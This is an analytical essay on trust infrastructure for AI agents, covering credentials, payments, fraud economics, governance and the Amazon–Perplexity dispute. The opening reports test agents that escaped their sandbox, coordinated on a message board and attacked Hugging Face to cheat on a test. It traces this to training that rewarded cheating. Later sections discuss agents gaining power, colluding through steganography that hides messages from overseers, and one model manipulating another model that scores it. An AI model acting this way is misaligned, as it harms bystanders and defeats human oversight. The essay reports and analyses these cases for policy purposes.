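In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability, though none of their users had told them to attack it (OpenAI, 2026). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the full extent of the models' abilities. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and looked for the answers to the test.

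According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They coordinated through an improvised message board. Wu and colleagues cite an outside investigation that counted about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 that took part in the attack. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of an automated group of agents acting offensively without authorisation.

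The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models. The company detected and stopped the intrusion, then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Safeguards on the first commercial models it tried blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight model on its own computers.

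Tracing the attack worked much less well. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it still didn't know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day, a week after the intrusion had ended. OpenAI accepts that some earlier signals could have led to a faster response.

Several kinds of trust infrastructure might have made a difference, though not equally:

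- Agent IDs would probably have achieved little. The agents used other people's credentials, which they had found exposed on the internet, and an agent that is breaking in has no reason to show its own ID.
- Credentials that work only together with a private key would have made the exposed ones useless by themselves. The agents also exploited unknown software flaws, so they might still have found another way in.
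- A shared channel for reporting incidents could have shortened the week of uncertainty, if AI companies had checked their own logs against Hugging Face's report.
- A compensation scheme like that of Hua and colleagues would have paid nothing, because it covers only people registered for a session with the agent. Hugging Face was a bystander.

Better containment at OpenAI would probably have mattered more than any of these. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its models in ChatGPT can make them more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. It also found in early experiments that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The incident is strong evidence that agents can coordinate an attack nobody ordered. But because both of these safeguards are one company's controls on its own system, it is weaker evidence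 that a lack of shared infrastructure was to blame.

### Large and irreversible failures

Hammond and colleagues give two military examples of how automation can leave people too little time. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted the system.

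Nagaraj and Lee argue that detection can't substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. In their model, this follows from assuming that no review can intercept the harmful action. That assumption fits a leaked secret or a missile launch, but a bank can still intercept a payment it holds for an hour, so engineers can make some actions reversible by adding a delay.

This premise has the least evidence of the four. No failure of AI agents has come close to a catastrophe. Hugging Face recovered, and so did the stock market after the 2010 flash crash. Mass harm also seems to require somebody to give agents control of something dangerous, such as a power grid, a weapon or a fleet of robots with known security flaws. Withholding that control takes less effort and is more reliable than any credential.

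Many separate operators make these decisions, and each sees only its own part. Nagaraj and Lee show that operators spend too little on prevention when a failure can spread, because much of the harm falls on others. A power company may judge correctly that an agent saves it more than the agent puts at risk on its own network, but using the agent may still leave its neighbours worse off.

Even a small chance of catastrophe could justify some spending. If a £100 billion failure had a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, and trust infrastructure cut that chance by a tenth, the infrastructure would save an average of £10 million a year. But nobody has good evidence for either the chance or the size of the cut, and if the yearly chance were one in a million, the saving would be only £10,000.

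### Misaligned agents

Some researchers would say that this argument misplaces the danger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) locates it in capable agents whose goals conflict with people's. A developer may give an agent a goal with loopholes, as lawmakers do with tax codes, or an agent may learn a goal that fits its training but leads to unintended behavior once it is in use. Either agent may try to preserve itself and gain power, since both help with almost any goal. Such an agent could get around credential checks by stealing a credential or persuading a person to issue one.

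The Hugging Face attack fits this account well. OpenAI's review found that training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for probing their surroundings. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them. The agents apparently kept trying tasks they couldn't solve honestly and turned to other methods, and nobody had deceived them about whom they were dealing with.

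Defenders of infrastructure can reply that limits set outside the agent, such as a card issuer's, work regardless of the agent's goals. OpenAI recommends using several independent controls, so that an agent must defeat all of them. If three independent controls each stop nine attempts in ten, only one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 700 agents try once each, there is about an even chance that at least one will succeed, and it can tell the others how.

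Trust infrastructure therefore seems useful against agents that are careless, compromised or moderately capable, but much less useful against a system that finds flaws faster than anyone can repair them. ARIA leaves alignment mostly to industry, so its programme depends on others to solve the part of the problem that most worries Bengio and colleagues.

### Handing over power sooner

Making agents safer to use will encourage people to use them more. Suppose good infrastructure halves the chance that any one agent causes serious harm, and firms respond by giving three times as many agents control over money and machines. The expected number of agents that cause serious harm would then rise by half.

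ARIA accepts that speeding up autonomous systems could be dangerous if people can't see why those systems act as they do. Some people would rather not build such agents, and ARIA replies that agents are coming anyway and need the right infrastructure. This argument is persuasive for agents that firms would have deployed regardless, like those already logging in to bank accounts. It doesn't cover the extra agents that firms deploy only because the infrastructure exists, and ARIA hopes there will be many.

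One way to limit the problem is to start with the parts that restrain agents, such as spending limits, tamper-evident logs and ways to cancel an agent's authority. These are useful even if the number of agents never grows. Tools that let agents sign larger contracts without human review mostly add to what agents can do, so they could be added later, once the restraints have held up under attack.

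### Tools for collusion

Conspirators usually have trouble trusting one another, and private channels, binding promises and zero-knowledge proofs would help them as much as they help a clinic and a reseller. ARIA worries about this too, yet its list of new kinds of interaction open to agents includes steganography, which hides a message inside an ordinary one so that an overseer won't notice it.

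Agents may collude without intending to. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) cites research in which hidden communication arose because the training reward was badly specified. Many plans for controlling AI have one model check another, and those plans fail if the two cooperate. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on documents that described how to manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score highly. The model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4 per cent of cases when told that another model would score the reviews, and never when told that people would.

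Keeping the tools secret wouldn't achieve much, because cryptography is already public and the agents that attacked Hugging Face built their message board from ordinary software. ARIA plans to publish its programme's work by default after 60 days, while holding back details of security flaws. The choice of tools matters more than their secrecy, because a channel that only the two agents can read makes collusion easier, while a log that principals can inspect makes it harder. In the refrigerator sale, the agents could hide their messages from outsiders but keep a full copy for the clinic and the reseller.

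### AI that doesn't act

Bengio and colleagues propose avoiding much of the danger by building a different kind of AI, which they call "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain what the AI observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. The AI would have no goals to pursue in the world. A clinic could ask it how likely a used refrigerator is to fail, but it would not buy the refrigerator for the clinic.

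That is also the proposal's main practical weakness. Someone who wants an AI to buy a refrigerator will prefer an agent, and a firm could turn a good question-answering system into an agent by connecting it to a program that acts on its answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the commercial pressure to build agents. Their paper sets out a research plan rather than a finished system, which includes several measures to keep agency from emerging unintentionally.

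They also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and the guardrail would block the action if that probability was too high. ARIA says its approach and the non-agentic one are not necessarily opposed, and the guardrail is a good example of how they could be combined. Several firms could share one guardrail, as they share a card network.

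The guardrail would still need information about what other agents were doing. If it checked each purchase separately during the refrigerator shortage, it would not flag a clinic buying a spare. To detect the harm, it would need data showing that 29 other clinics were doing the same, and those clinics would need a secure way to share that data.

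## The argument that missing trust infrastructure holds back useful agents

Nobody keeps a record of deals that don't happen. If the clinic decides that an unfamiliar reseller is too risky and makes do with its old refrigerator, there is no fraud to report and no claim to file. The economic argument for trust infrastructure is about losses of this kind:

1. Many worthwhile deals fail because finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them cost too much.
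2. Agents make finding and agreeing much cheaper.
3. Enforcement stays expensive because neither side has enough assurance about the other.
4. Shared infrastructure would make enforcement cheaper, and would save more than it costs.

### What it costs to make a deal

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist, when a manager could in principle buy every task from whoever offered the best price. He answered that using a market has costs, because someone has to find out prices, negotiate and draw up contracts. Employing someone replaces many small contracts with one. A firm stops growing when doing one more job itself costs as much as buying it in. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that AI agents could do much of this market work very cheaply. They expect agents to change what firms make and what they buy, and to let people attempt things that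 otherwise wouldn't be worth the trouble.

In 1960 Coase argued that when neighbours can bargain over a harm at no cost, their starting rights decide who ends up richer but not what they do. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* applies this to a delivery truck that pays residents a "clean air fee" to use their street, an example ARIA later borrowed. Suppose the short cut saves the delivery firm £3 and does 2p of harm to each of 50 households, or £1 in all. If the residents have the right to keep the truck out, the firm can offer them £2 and both sides gain. If the truck has the right to drive through, the residents won't pay £3 to prevent £1 of harm. The truck uses the street in both cases, and if the harm were £5 it would stay out in both.

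The deal creates only £2 of value, and if each of the 50 households spent one minute bargaining, at £12 an hour, their time would cost £10. Agents might settle it for a penny, and the rest of the £2 would have to cover enforcement. The residents need to know which truck came, and the firm needs to know that it is paying 50 real households and not one resident with 50 accounts. Krier suggests automated escrow and reputation systems, with courts for a firm that refuses to pay.

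This example supports the first two premises better than the third. Residents generally have no right to charge trucks for using a public road, and no credential can give them one. They could pay trucks to stay away, but drivers who had never planned to come could ask for money too. Krier accepts that someone must first decide who holds which rights, and leaves that to democratic politics.

Making negotiation easier doesn't stop people from exaggerating either. Krier proposes that neighbours pool their agents into a club. Each household privately enters the least it would accept, and the software makes a single offer at a common price, so that inflating a figure only risks losing the deal. But if everyone must agree, the common price has to be at least the highest figure entered, so the household that enters it can still push the price up.

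### Why honest sellers leave

In 1970 another economist, George Akerlof, showed how buyers' ignorance of quality can destroy a market even when every item is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. In his example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car should change hands. But at a price *P*, only owners who value their cars at less than *P* will sell. The average quality on offer is then *P*/2, which is worth only ¾*P* to a buyer. No buyer who understands this will pay any price, so no cars are sold.

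The market for refrigerators is more forgiving if most of them are sound. Leave the vaccines aside for now, and suppose that a share *p* of the machines are junk that buyers can't recognise. A clinic will then pay at most

(1 − *p*) × £2,000,

and an honest reseller needs at least £1,200. At 30 per cent junk, the best price he can get is £1,400, so his profit falls from £400 to £200 even though his own machines are fine. Above 40 per cent he does better to leave. Only junk remains, and the buyers leave too.

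Akerlof noted that guarantees, brand names and licences help to prevent this. Shahidi and colleagues think agents could also help, by cross-checking sources and spotting discrepancies in markets such as used cars. This should work when the sources are independent of the seller. It will help much less if the seller's agent can make up a convincing service history as easily as the clinic's agent can read it.

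Agents already have trouble recognising honest sellers. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, reports that the scam-detection service Ask Silver found sites posing as established British retailers in ChatGPT's shopping recommendations. The magazine also points out that the payments industry has worked much harder on verifying buyers' agents than on verifying sellers.

### How much fraud a buyer can tolerate

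At £1,600, the clinic gains £400 from a good refrigerator and loses £1,600 on junk. It breaks even when

(1 − *p*) × 400 = *p* × 1,600,

which gives a limit of 20 per cent. In general, a buyer who stands to gain *G* or lose *L* can tolerate a fraud rate of up to *G* / (*G* + *L*). With £10,000 of vaccines also at risk, *L* is £11,600, which gives the clinic's earlier limit of about 3.3 per cent.

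The clinic's payment method also matters. Suppose the clinic can recover the price nine times in ten by disputing a card charge, but can never recover a bank transfer.

| Payment and contents | Average loss on a bad machine | Highest tolerable fraud rate |
|---|---|---|
| Card, nothing valuable inside | £160 | 71% |
| Transfer, nothing valuable inside | £1,600 | 20% |
| Card, £10,000 of vaccines inside | £10,160 | 3.8% |
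| Transfer, £10,000 of vaccines inside | £11,600 | 3.3% |

A good chance of a refund makes an ordinary purchase safe even in a market full of dishonest sellers, but it hardly helps a buyer whose main loss would be something other than the price paid.

The same fraud rate can therefore deter some buyers and not others. If 10 per cent of refrigerators are junk, a buyer with nothing valuable to store still gains £200 on average when it pays by transfer, so it will keep buying and sometimes get cheated. The clinic would lose £800 on average, so it should not buy. Adoption can be fast in one part of a market while there is no trade at all in another.

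The same figures show what assurance is worth. If a check cut the clinic's risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the purchase would go from not worth making to an average gain of

0.99 × 400 − 0.01 × 11,600 = £280.

The clinic should pay up to £280 for that check. An engineer's visit could well cost as much, so sharing the cost is attractive. A checking scheme that costs £5 million a year would cost £5 a deal if it covered a million such deals, but at £280 a deal it would need about 18,000 deals a year to break even. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for large markets and doubtful for small ones. The premise also depends on the scheme checking the right thing, since even a perfect register of agents would leave the clinic's risk at 10 per cent if the problem was in the compressors.

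Assurance about who is behind a deal can even spoil it. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of Disney, which bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that the owners wouldn't raise their prices. Infrastructure that identified every principal would have ruined that plan.

### Adoption in 2026

Meta launched its Muse agent in the United States on 8 September. Americans downloaded it about 10.2 million times within 40 days, according to Sensor Tower estimates reported in EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). Only 11 other apps had passed 10 million as quickly. In October, Meta told investors that shopping was the most common use of Muse and that purchases averaged more than $200, according to Birch.

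The download figure exaggerates how many people rely on Muse. Sensor Tower put seven-day retention at 30 per cent, which suggests that around 3 million people were still using the app a week after they installed it. Meta also spent an estimated 39 per cent of its advertising money on promoting Muse in the first weeks of October. A few expensive purchases can produce a high average, so the $200 figure doesn't show that many people let Muse do their shopping.

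Card networks have made agent payments possible across much of Europe. Visa's agents are already buying there, and Birch reports that Mastercard has enabled all its European card issuers for Agent Pay. He adds that an agent in Denmark has carried out a whole payment on its own for the first time, through Danske Bank and Mastercard. There have probably been few such payments so far, since a first one is still reported as news.

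The British retailer John Lewis said in September that searches from AI agents had risen from 0.3 to 2.5 per cent in a year, according to *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. This is rapid growth from a very small base, and many of those searches won't have ended in a sale.

None of these figures separates new deals from those that would have happened without agents. Someone who has Muse order shoes she would have ordered herself saves a few minutes, but the economic argument is about new deals. The forecast by McKinsey and others that agents could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of transactions a year by 2030 doesn't separate the two either.

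### Careless use instead of none

The main objection is that people are adopting agents quickly without trust infrastructure, so its absence may lead them to use agents carelessly rather than avoid them. OpenClaw gained millions of users while a sizeable share of its add-ons were malicious. *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (Hale, 2026) describes customers who gave agents access to their accounts without waiting for their banks' approval.

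In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar argues that agent payments are in real use but keep being held back by hesitation whenever the stakes are high. He compares them to online shopping, which he says took off only once encryption and the browser padlock gave people a reason to trust a stranger's website with a card number. But he also describes how the payments industry put up with insecure magnetic-stripe cards until fraud forced it to adopt chips. Until then, people went on using their cards despite heavy losses from the poor security. Shikiar runs the FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for agents' payments, so he has an interest in the comparison to online shopping.

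Much of today's adoption also depends on infrastructure that already exists. A shopper who lets an agent spend $200 by card can usually dispute the charge. She is therefore in the top row of the table, where being careless carries little risk.

On 22 September six banks (NatWest, Bank of America, Capital One, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB) warned that agents might steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection, The Express Tribune reports. If an agent switched from card to transfer, the second row of the table would apply to the shopper instead of the first, perhaps without her noticing. The banks also warned about agents that ask for card details and type them into websites. They found that customers were enthusiastic about agents but worried that an agent might buy the wrong thing, overspend or fall for a scam, and were unsure who would help them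 if it did.

The banks want shops to know when they are dealing with an agent. They also want each purchase to have an auditable record of what the customer asked for and authorized, and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, notes that other financial technology and payment companies are already going ahead. That gives the banks a commercial reason to call for common rules, although the risks they describe are real.

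Infrastructure is still valuable if people are careless, because it stops them from making bad purchases. Suppose the clinic believes that 1 per cent of refrigerators are junk when the true figure is 10 per cent. It will buy one and lose £800 on average. With accurate information it would not buy, so good infrastructure would reduce the number of deals and leave people better off.

### What people tell surveys

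Surveys mostly find that people want more assurance before they delegate. In NatWest's *Agentic Payments*, the bank's payments lead, Lee McNabb, concludes that customers want reassurance as well as convenience. According to separate NatWest findings, consumers want visibility and control. Merchants had other worries, such as losing direct contact with their customers and having agents compare them on price alone. Better credentials wouldn't address these worries and might make them worse by letting more agents in.

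The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 senior finance and risk staff at British online retailers. Most firms were preparing for agents, and the biggest barrier was uncertainty over who is liable when something goes wrong. Mastercard reports that financial institutions overwhelmingly name trust as the main barrier, and that most expect fraud to rise significantly. Mastercard, which sells trust frameworks, also warns in *Building trust and security in agentic commerce* that adoption may slow without a modern one.

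These answers are weak evidence about behaviour. Risk managers' job is to worry about risk, and people who tell a bank that they want control may still download Muse. An experiment would be much more informative. A company like Meta could promise a random half of its users a full refund for any mistake their agent made, then compare what the two halves let their agents buy. If users with the guarantee let their agents buy much more expensive things, or buy from less familiar sellers, then a lack of assurance had been holding them back.

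A company's reasons for dropping a feature can be just as hard to determine. *The Agentic Shift*, an industry newsletter, reports that OpenAI stopped handling purchases directly in ChatGPT and began sending shoppers to other companies' apps. OpenAI may have been worried about fraud and refunds, or it may have found that running a checkout for other retailers was more work than it was worth.

### Deals that still aren't happening

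Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt AI agents first in markets where they already pay human agents or rely on big matching platforms, such as housing and jobs. People in these markets make large, rare decisions, often when dealing with someone who knows much more. But buyers in these markets can tolerate very little fraud. If a family would gain £5,000 from a good house purchase and lose £100,000 to a fraudulent seller, it should walk away when the chance of fraud is above about 4.8 per cent.

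Several big American banks won't let outside agents move large sums on their own, which is the clearest case of distrust holding back a use of agents. Customers who hand over their passwords evidently want agents to do more. But the banks also profit from idle deposits, so distrust may not be their only reason for refusing.

Buying from abroad should be another such use, because a small buyer can rarely afford to sue a foreign seller. This argument is based more on the cost of suing than on data about cross-border purchases. Card payments already give buyers some protection across borders, so trust infrastructure would matter most for bank transfers and for sums too large for a card.

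A clinic making a medical purchase needs evidence about the machine itself, because a refund does little to make up for spoiled vaccines or a harmed patient. Some medical decisions also require a licensed professional's approval. Better credentials for agents wouldn't remove that requirement, and probably shouldn't.

The argument is hardest to judge for deals between two agents. Most of the purchases that Meta and the card networks describe involve an agent buying from an ordinary shop, so they are little evidence of whether strangers' agents would haggle with each other. Anthropic's Project Deal showed that agents can haggle on behalf of colleagues. Distrust could explain why this remains rare among strangers, but so could the poor prices that agents got in Microsoft's tests. Even with perfect escrow, a clinic that expects its agent to pay close to £2,000 has little reason to let it bargain.

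Companies are also releasing trust infrastructure alongside the agents. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard have released products for managing the risks of agents, and are working with the payments company Ant International on a shared know-your-agent protocol. A rise in purchases from unfamiliar sellers soon after such tools become common would be some evidence for the argument, but if models improved at the same time, it would be hard to tell which caused the rise.

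### When anyone can haggle with everyone

Cheaper negotiation may not be an improvement once everyone has it. Suppose 1,000 clinics each want a refrigerator and there are 200 resellers. If staff make the enquiries and each clinic contacts three resellers, each reseller hears from 15 clinics on average. If agents make them and contact all 200 resellers, each reseller hears from all 1,000 clinics, but the clinics still buy only 1,000 refrigerators. If a reseller spends 5p of computing on each enquiry, the average computing cost per sale rises from 15p to £10.

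Shahidi and colleagues describe the same congestion in hiring, where AI makes it easy to send tailored applications and employers struggle to pick out the good ones. A reader of Krier's essay objected that some of the friction had been useful. A carefully written letter used to show that an applicant really wanted the job, but it shows very little if an agent can write a thousand.

Bargaining can also turn into an arms race. Suppose the clinic and the reseller would each get £400 from the sale, and either can spend £50 on extra computing that wins £100 from the other side. If only the clinic does this, it ends up with £450 and the reseller with £300. The reseller would then do better to spend £50 too, which leaves each with £350. Each side does better by spending, whatever the other does, so both spend and together they waste £100. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that the price of an agent's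 services could rise in proportion to the stakes if more computing buys better results. Trust infrastructure wouldn't prevent the arms race, since both agents are honest and keep every promise.

Sellers can respond to easier searching by making prices harder to compare. The internet largely failed to push shops towards a single low price, although many economists had expected it to. When products differ, easier searching can even raise prices, because buyers find the version that suits them best and will pay more for it. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that agents' overall effect on people's welfare is still an open question.

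Charging a small fee for each enquiry would reduce the congestion. Cloudflare already lets websites charge automated visitors for each page they fetch. At 10p an enquiry, the clinic would pay 30p to ask three resellers and £20 to ask all 200, so it would have a reason to be selective. But the resellers would have to collect thousands of 10p payments from strangers, which would be worthwhile only if checking and processing each one cost much less than 10p.

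## Who should run the infrastructure

Besides software, collecting 10p for each enquiry requires somebody to keep the list of agents that may enquire, decide which ones to remove, and refund the clinic if the system charges it twice. Public bodies could do this, or companies that already act as intermediaries between buyers and sellers. A third option is an open protocol, a published set of rules that anyone can build into their software, with no single operator.

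### Rules, exclusions and errors

| | Card networks, AI labs and web-security firms | Public bodies | Open protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules? | The company, in its contracts | Legislators and regulators | A standards group, often staffed by interested firms |
| Who can exclude an agent? | The company | An official, usually subject to appeal | Nobody centrally, but any shop can refuse it |
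| Who sees the data? | The company | The agency, and perhaps the rest of the government | Only the two sides, or everyone if the records are on a public blockchain |
| Who pays? | Mostly merchants, who pass the cost on to buyers | Taxpayers, or users through fees | Each participant, plus whoever funds the upkeep |
| Who answers for errors? | The company, up to any limit in its contract | The state, through complaints and courts | Often nobody |

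Suppose a rival falsely reports the reseller's agent as fraudulent. If Visa removes the agent from its directory, the reseller has to persuade Visa to restore it, under terms that Visa wrote. A public register would probably have to give him reasons and an appeal, but the appeal could take months. Under Web Bot Auth, he publishes his key at his own domain, where nobody else can delete it, but clinics can still refuse to accept it.

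Many real systems combine open formats with company control. Visa's protocol, for example, builds on the open Web Bot Auth, but Visa controls its own directory. An open format therefore doesn't stop one company from controlling access.

### Why large firms have a head start

A credential is worth little until many people on both sides use it. Suppose 100 clinics a year send enquiries to the reseller, and supporting a new credential costs him £1,000 a year. For every ten enquiries from clinics that carry the credential, he makes one sale that distrust would otherwise have prevented, worth £400 to him. If a share *s* of the clinics carry it, he gains

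£4,000 × *s* − £1,000,

so he should support it only if *s* is above 25 per cent.

Clinics face a similar choice. Suppose the credential costs a clinic £50 a year and saves it £200 a year if every reseller accepts it, with the saving falling in proportion if fewer do. Signing up then leaves the clinic better off only if more than a quarter of resellers accept the credential. If everyone joined, each reseller would gain £3,000 a year and each clinic £150, but no reseller or clinic has a reason to join first.

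A firm whose assistant serves 30 per cent of the clinics can solve this by turning on the credential for all of them in one update. Resellers then have a reason to support it, and the other clinics follow. A start-up that serves 3 per cent would have to pay each reseller £880 a year to join, even if its credential were better. Visa and Mastercard have a similar advantage because they are already linked to banks and merchants.

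Governments can also get a system started by requiring one side to accept it. The EU is doing this with its digital identity wallet, which financial institutions will have to accept.

### What is in use and what is still a draft

| System | Main body behind it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth | Internet Engineering Task Force | In wide use for giving apps limited access to accounts |
| Passkeys | FIDO Alliance | In use on billions of accounts, to identify people |
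| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | In use for purchases |
| Digital identities for agents | Estonian government | Available |
| Web Bot Auth | Internet Engineering Task Force | Working-group draft, September |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google, now hosted by the FIDO Alliance | Published as version 0.2, with bank transfers still to come |
| Verifiable Intent | Mastercard | Draft version 0.1 in mid-2026 |
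| Agent Name Service | Linux Foundation | Announced by July |
| Agent identity project | NIST | Concept paper, first draft in February |
| Digital identity wallet | European Union | Can identify a person, but can't yet carry a limited permission for an agent |

The widely used open standards identify people or give apps access to accounts. Most agent-specific work is either a draft or controlled by one company.

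NIST's work is at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how firms can apply existing identity standards to agents, and invited comments until 2 April. Such a demonstration can show firms how to combine commercial products, but it doesn't oblige anyone to use them.

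Shikiar, writing for the World Economic Forum, believes the industry is converging on open standards that work together. DTI thinks the situation is more complicated, because some projects confuse finding an agent with identifying it. Google leads one of these projects, Agentic Resource Discovery, a self-described search engine for agents. A directory like that could help the clinic find the reseller's agent without identifying who will pay if the refrigerator fails.

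### What to leave to governments

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan expects private companies to supply most of the infrastructure agents need. People are more likely to use an agent they can control, so developers have a reason to build spending limits, previews and undo functions. Agents are also more useful if they can interact with websites and one another, which gives companies a reason to build identification and communication protocols.

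That incentive is weaker for dangers that affect everyone. Few customers choose an agent because it adds little to the risk of a system-wide failure, such as one malicious instruction hijacking every business that uses the same agent. Companies could pool anonymised data to spot such failures, and "circuit breakers" could temporarily restrict agents in an emergency. But competitors may be reluctant to share the information this requires.

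Chan finds only one task that clearly needs a government, which is giving others a way to check official IDs, for example by publishing a public key. Otherwise he recommends that public agencies monitor whether private systems are secure, whether they treat all agents fairly and whether they work with rival systems. If the agencies find problems, governments could bring companies together to agree on standards, regulate the companies, or set up trusted institutions. He sees no case yet for going further, partly because governments may lack the technical skill and users may fear surveillance.

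Much of this forecast fits what companies have since built, including Visa's directory and Mastercard's records of what customers authorised. Its weak point is that it relies on monitoring to show when governments should act. Chan's own examples from finance are discouraging, since the United States created its Financial Stability Oversight Council only after the 2008 crisis and standardised circuit breakers only after the 1987 crash. Governments could at least agree in advance who may halt agents in an emergency, which costs little and doesn't require them to build anything.

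ARIA, a public funder, pays for infrastructure directly, but it looks for capabilities that are unlikely to appear without its help. This is mostly compatible with Chan's view, because companies have less reason to fund research that is years from a product. ARIA's open licences also mean no company can withdraw the software ARIA funds, but one company could still run the only version that anyone uses. Shikiar argues that no single company should try to vouch for the parties to every agent's transaction.

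### May a shop refuse a customer's agent?

Amazon has been fighting over this question with Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Amazon's complaint, as reported by PPC Land, Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of refusing to operate openly in the store, and Amazon then sued.

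In March 2026 a federal judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken federal and Californian computer-crime laws by continuing after Amazon told it to stop (Jones Day, 2026). But on 4 August a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted the ban.

*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the appeals court's reasoning depended on the way Perplexity's Comet browser works. The browser runs on the user's computer, which requests Amazon's pages. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to click. The court concluded that the user, rather than Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, with the help of a tool. It left that ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block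 Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling doesn't give agents a right to enter. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the ruling is narrow. The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under those two laws on the facts before it, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon has turned to contract law to enforce its user terms. In September it blocked Meta's Muse, telling users that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to. On 21 September it also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

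Meta may also be in a weaker position than Perplexity under the computer-crime laws. Muse runs on a machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). If that machine requests Amazon's pages, it is harder for Meta to argue that only the user is accessing them.

Amazon gives security and consent as its reasons for refusing agents. It says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords because they stay in secure storage. Both claims could be true, since Meta's systems might store a password that the model never sees. Amazon also compares agents to food-delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

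The case for the user rests on choice and competition. The appeals court said a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports Perplexity's argument that Amazon mainly wants to keep showing people advertisements. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue. An agent that goes straight to the best offer may ignore sponsored results. Perplexity also has a commercial interest, since it wants people to shop through its browser.

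Relying on terms of service could also expose customers to lawsuits. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, points out in comments on McCarthy's article that if the user is the one accessing the site, Amazon might be able to sue the user. People would then have to check every website's terms before sending an agent there. Goldman accepts that websites need some power to keep out hostile visitors, but expects them to claim more than they need.

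Agents that identify themselves are easier to block. TechSpot reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. If a shop asks agents to identify themselves and then blocks the ones that do, developers have a reason to disguise them.

A reasonable rule would let any shop require an agent to identify itself, show its user's permission and limit its traffic, and let the shop block agents that don't comply. A mandate could replace the stored password, which would remove one of Amazon's strongest objections. Whether a shop should be able to refuse an agent that complies depends on the shop's size. If one small reseller refuses the clinic's agent, the clinic can buy elsewhere. A refusal by a dominant platform does much more harm to buyers and rival agents, so competition authorities should have a say in it.

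### One system or several

Competition between credentials can prevent any of them from succeeding. Suppose five incompatible credentials each serve a fifth of the clinics. Supporting any one of them would bring the reseller £800 a year and cost £1,000, so he supports none. A single credential serving all the clinics would have earned him £3,000 a year after costs. A shared format could solve this. If he pays £1,000 to support the format and £50 for each additional credential that uses it, all five cost him £1,200 and bring in £4,000.

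If every shop relies on a single directory, a fault could stop every sale at once, and a thief who stole the directory's signing key could create false credentials that every shop would accept. Suppose each directory is out of service 0.1 per cent of the time and has a 1 per cent chance of such a theft each year, and that problems at one are independent of problems at the other.

| What the shop requires | Time per year when it can't check agents | Yearly chance that a thief can pass the check |
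|---|---|---|
| Approval from the only directory | 8.8 hours | 1% |
| Approval from either of two directories | 32 seconds | 2% |
| Approval from both directories | 17.5 hours | 0.01% |

A shop could accept approval from either of two directories for a £5 cable and require approval from both for a £1,600 refrigerator. Having two directories helps less if both use the same cloud company or signing software.

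Having several directories also lets the reseller list with another if one removes him unfairly. A fraudster can do the same unless the directories share their lists of offenders, but with shared lists, one false report could shut an honest reseller out of all of them. Each directory should therefore check a report itself before acting on it, and tell the reseller what the report alleges so that he can answer it.
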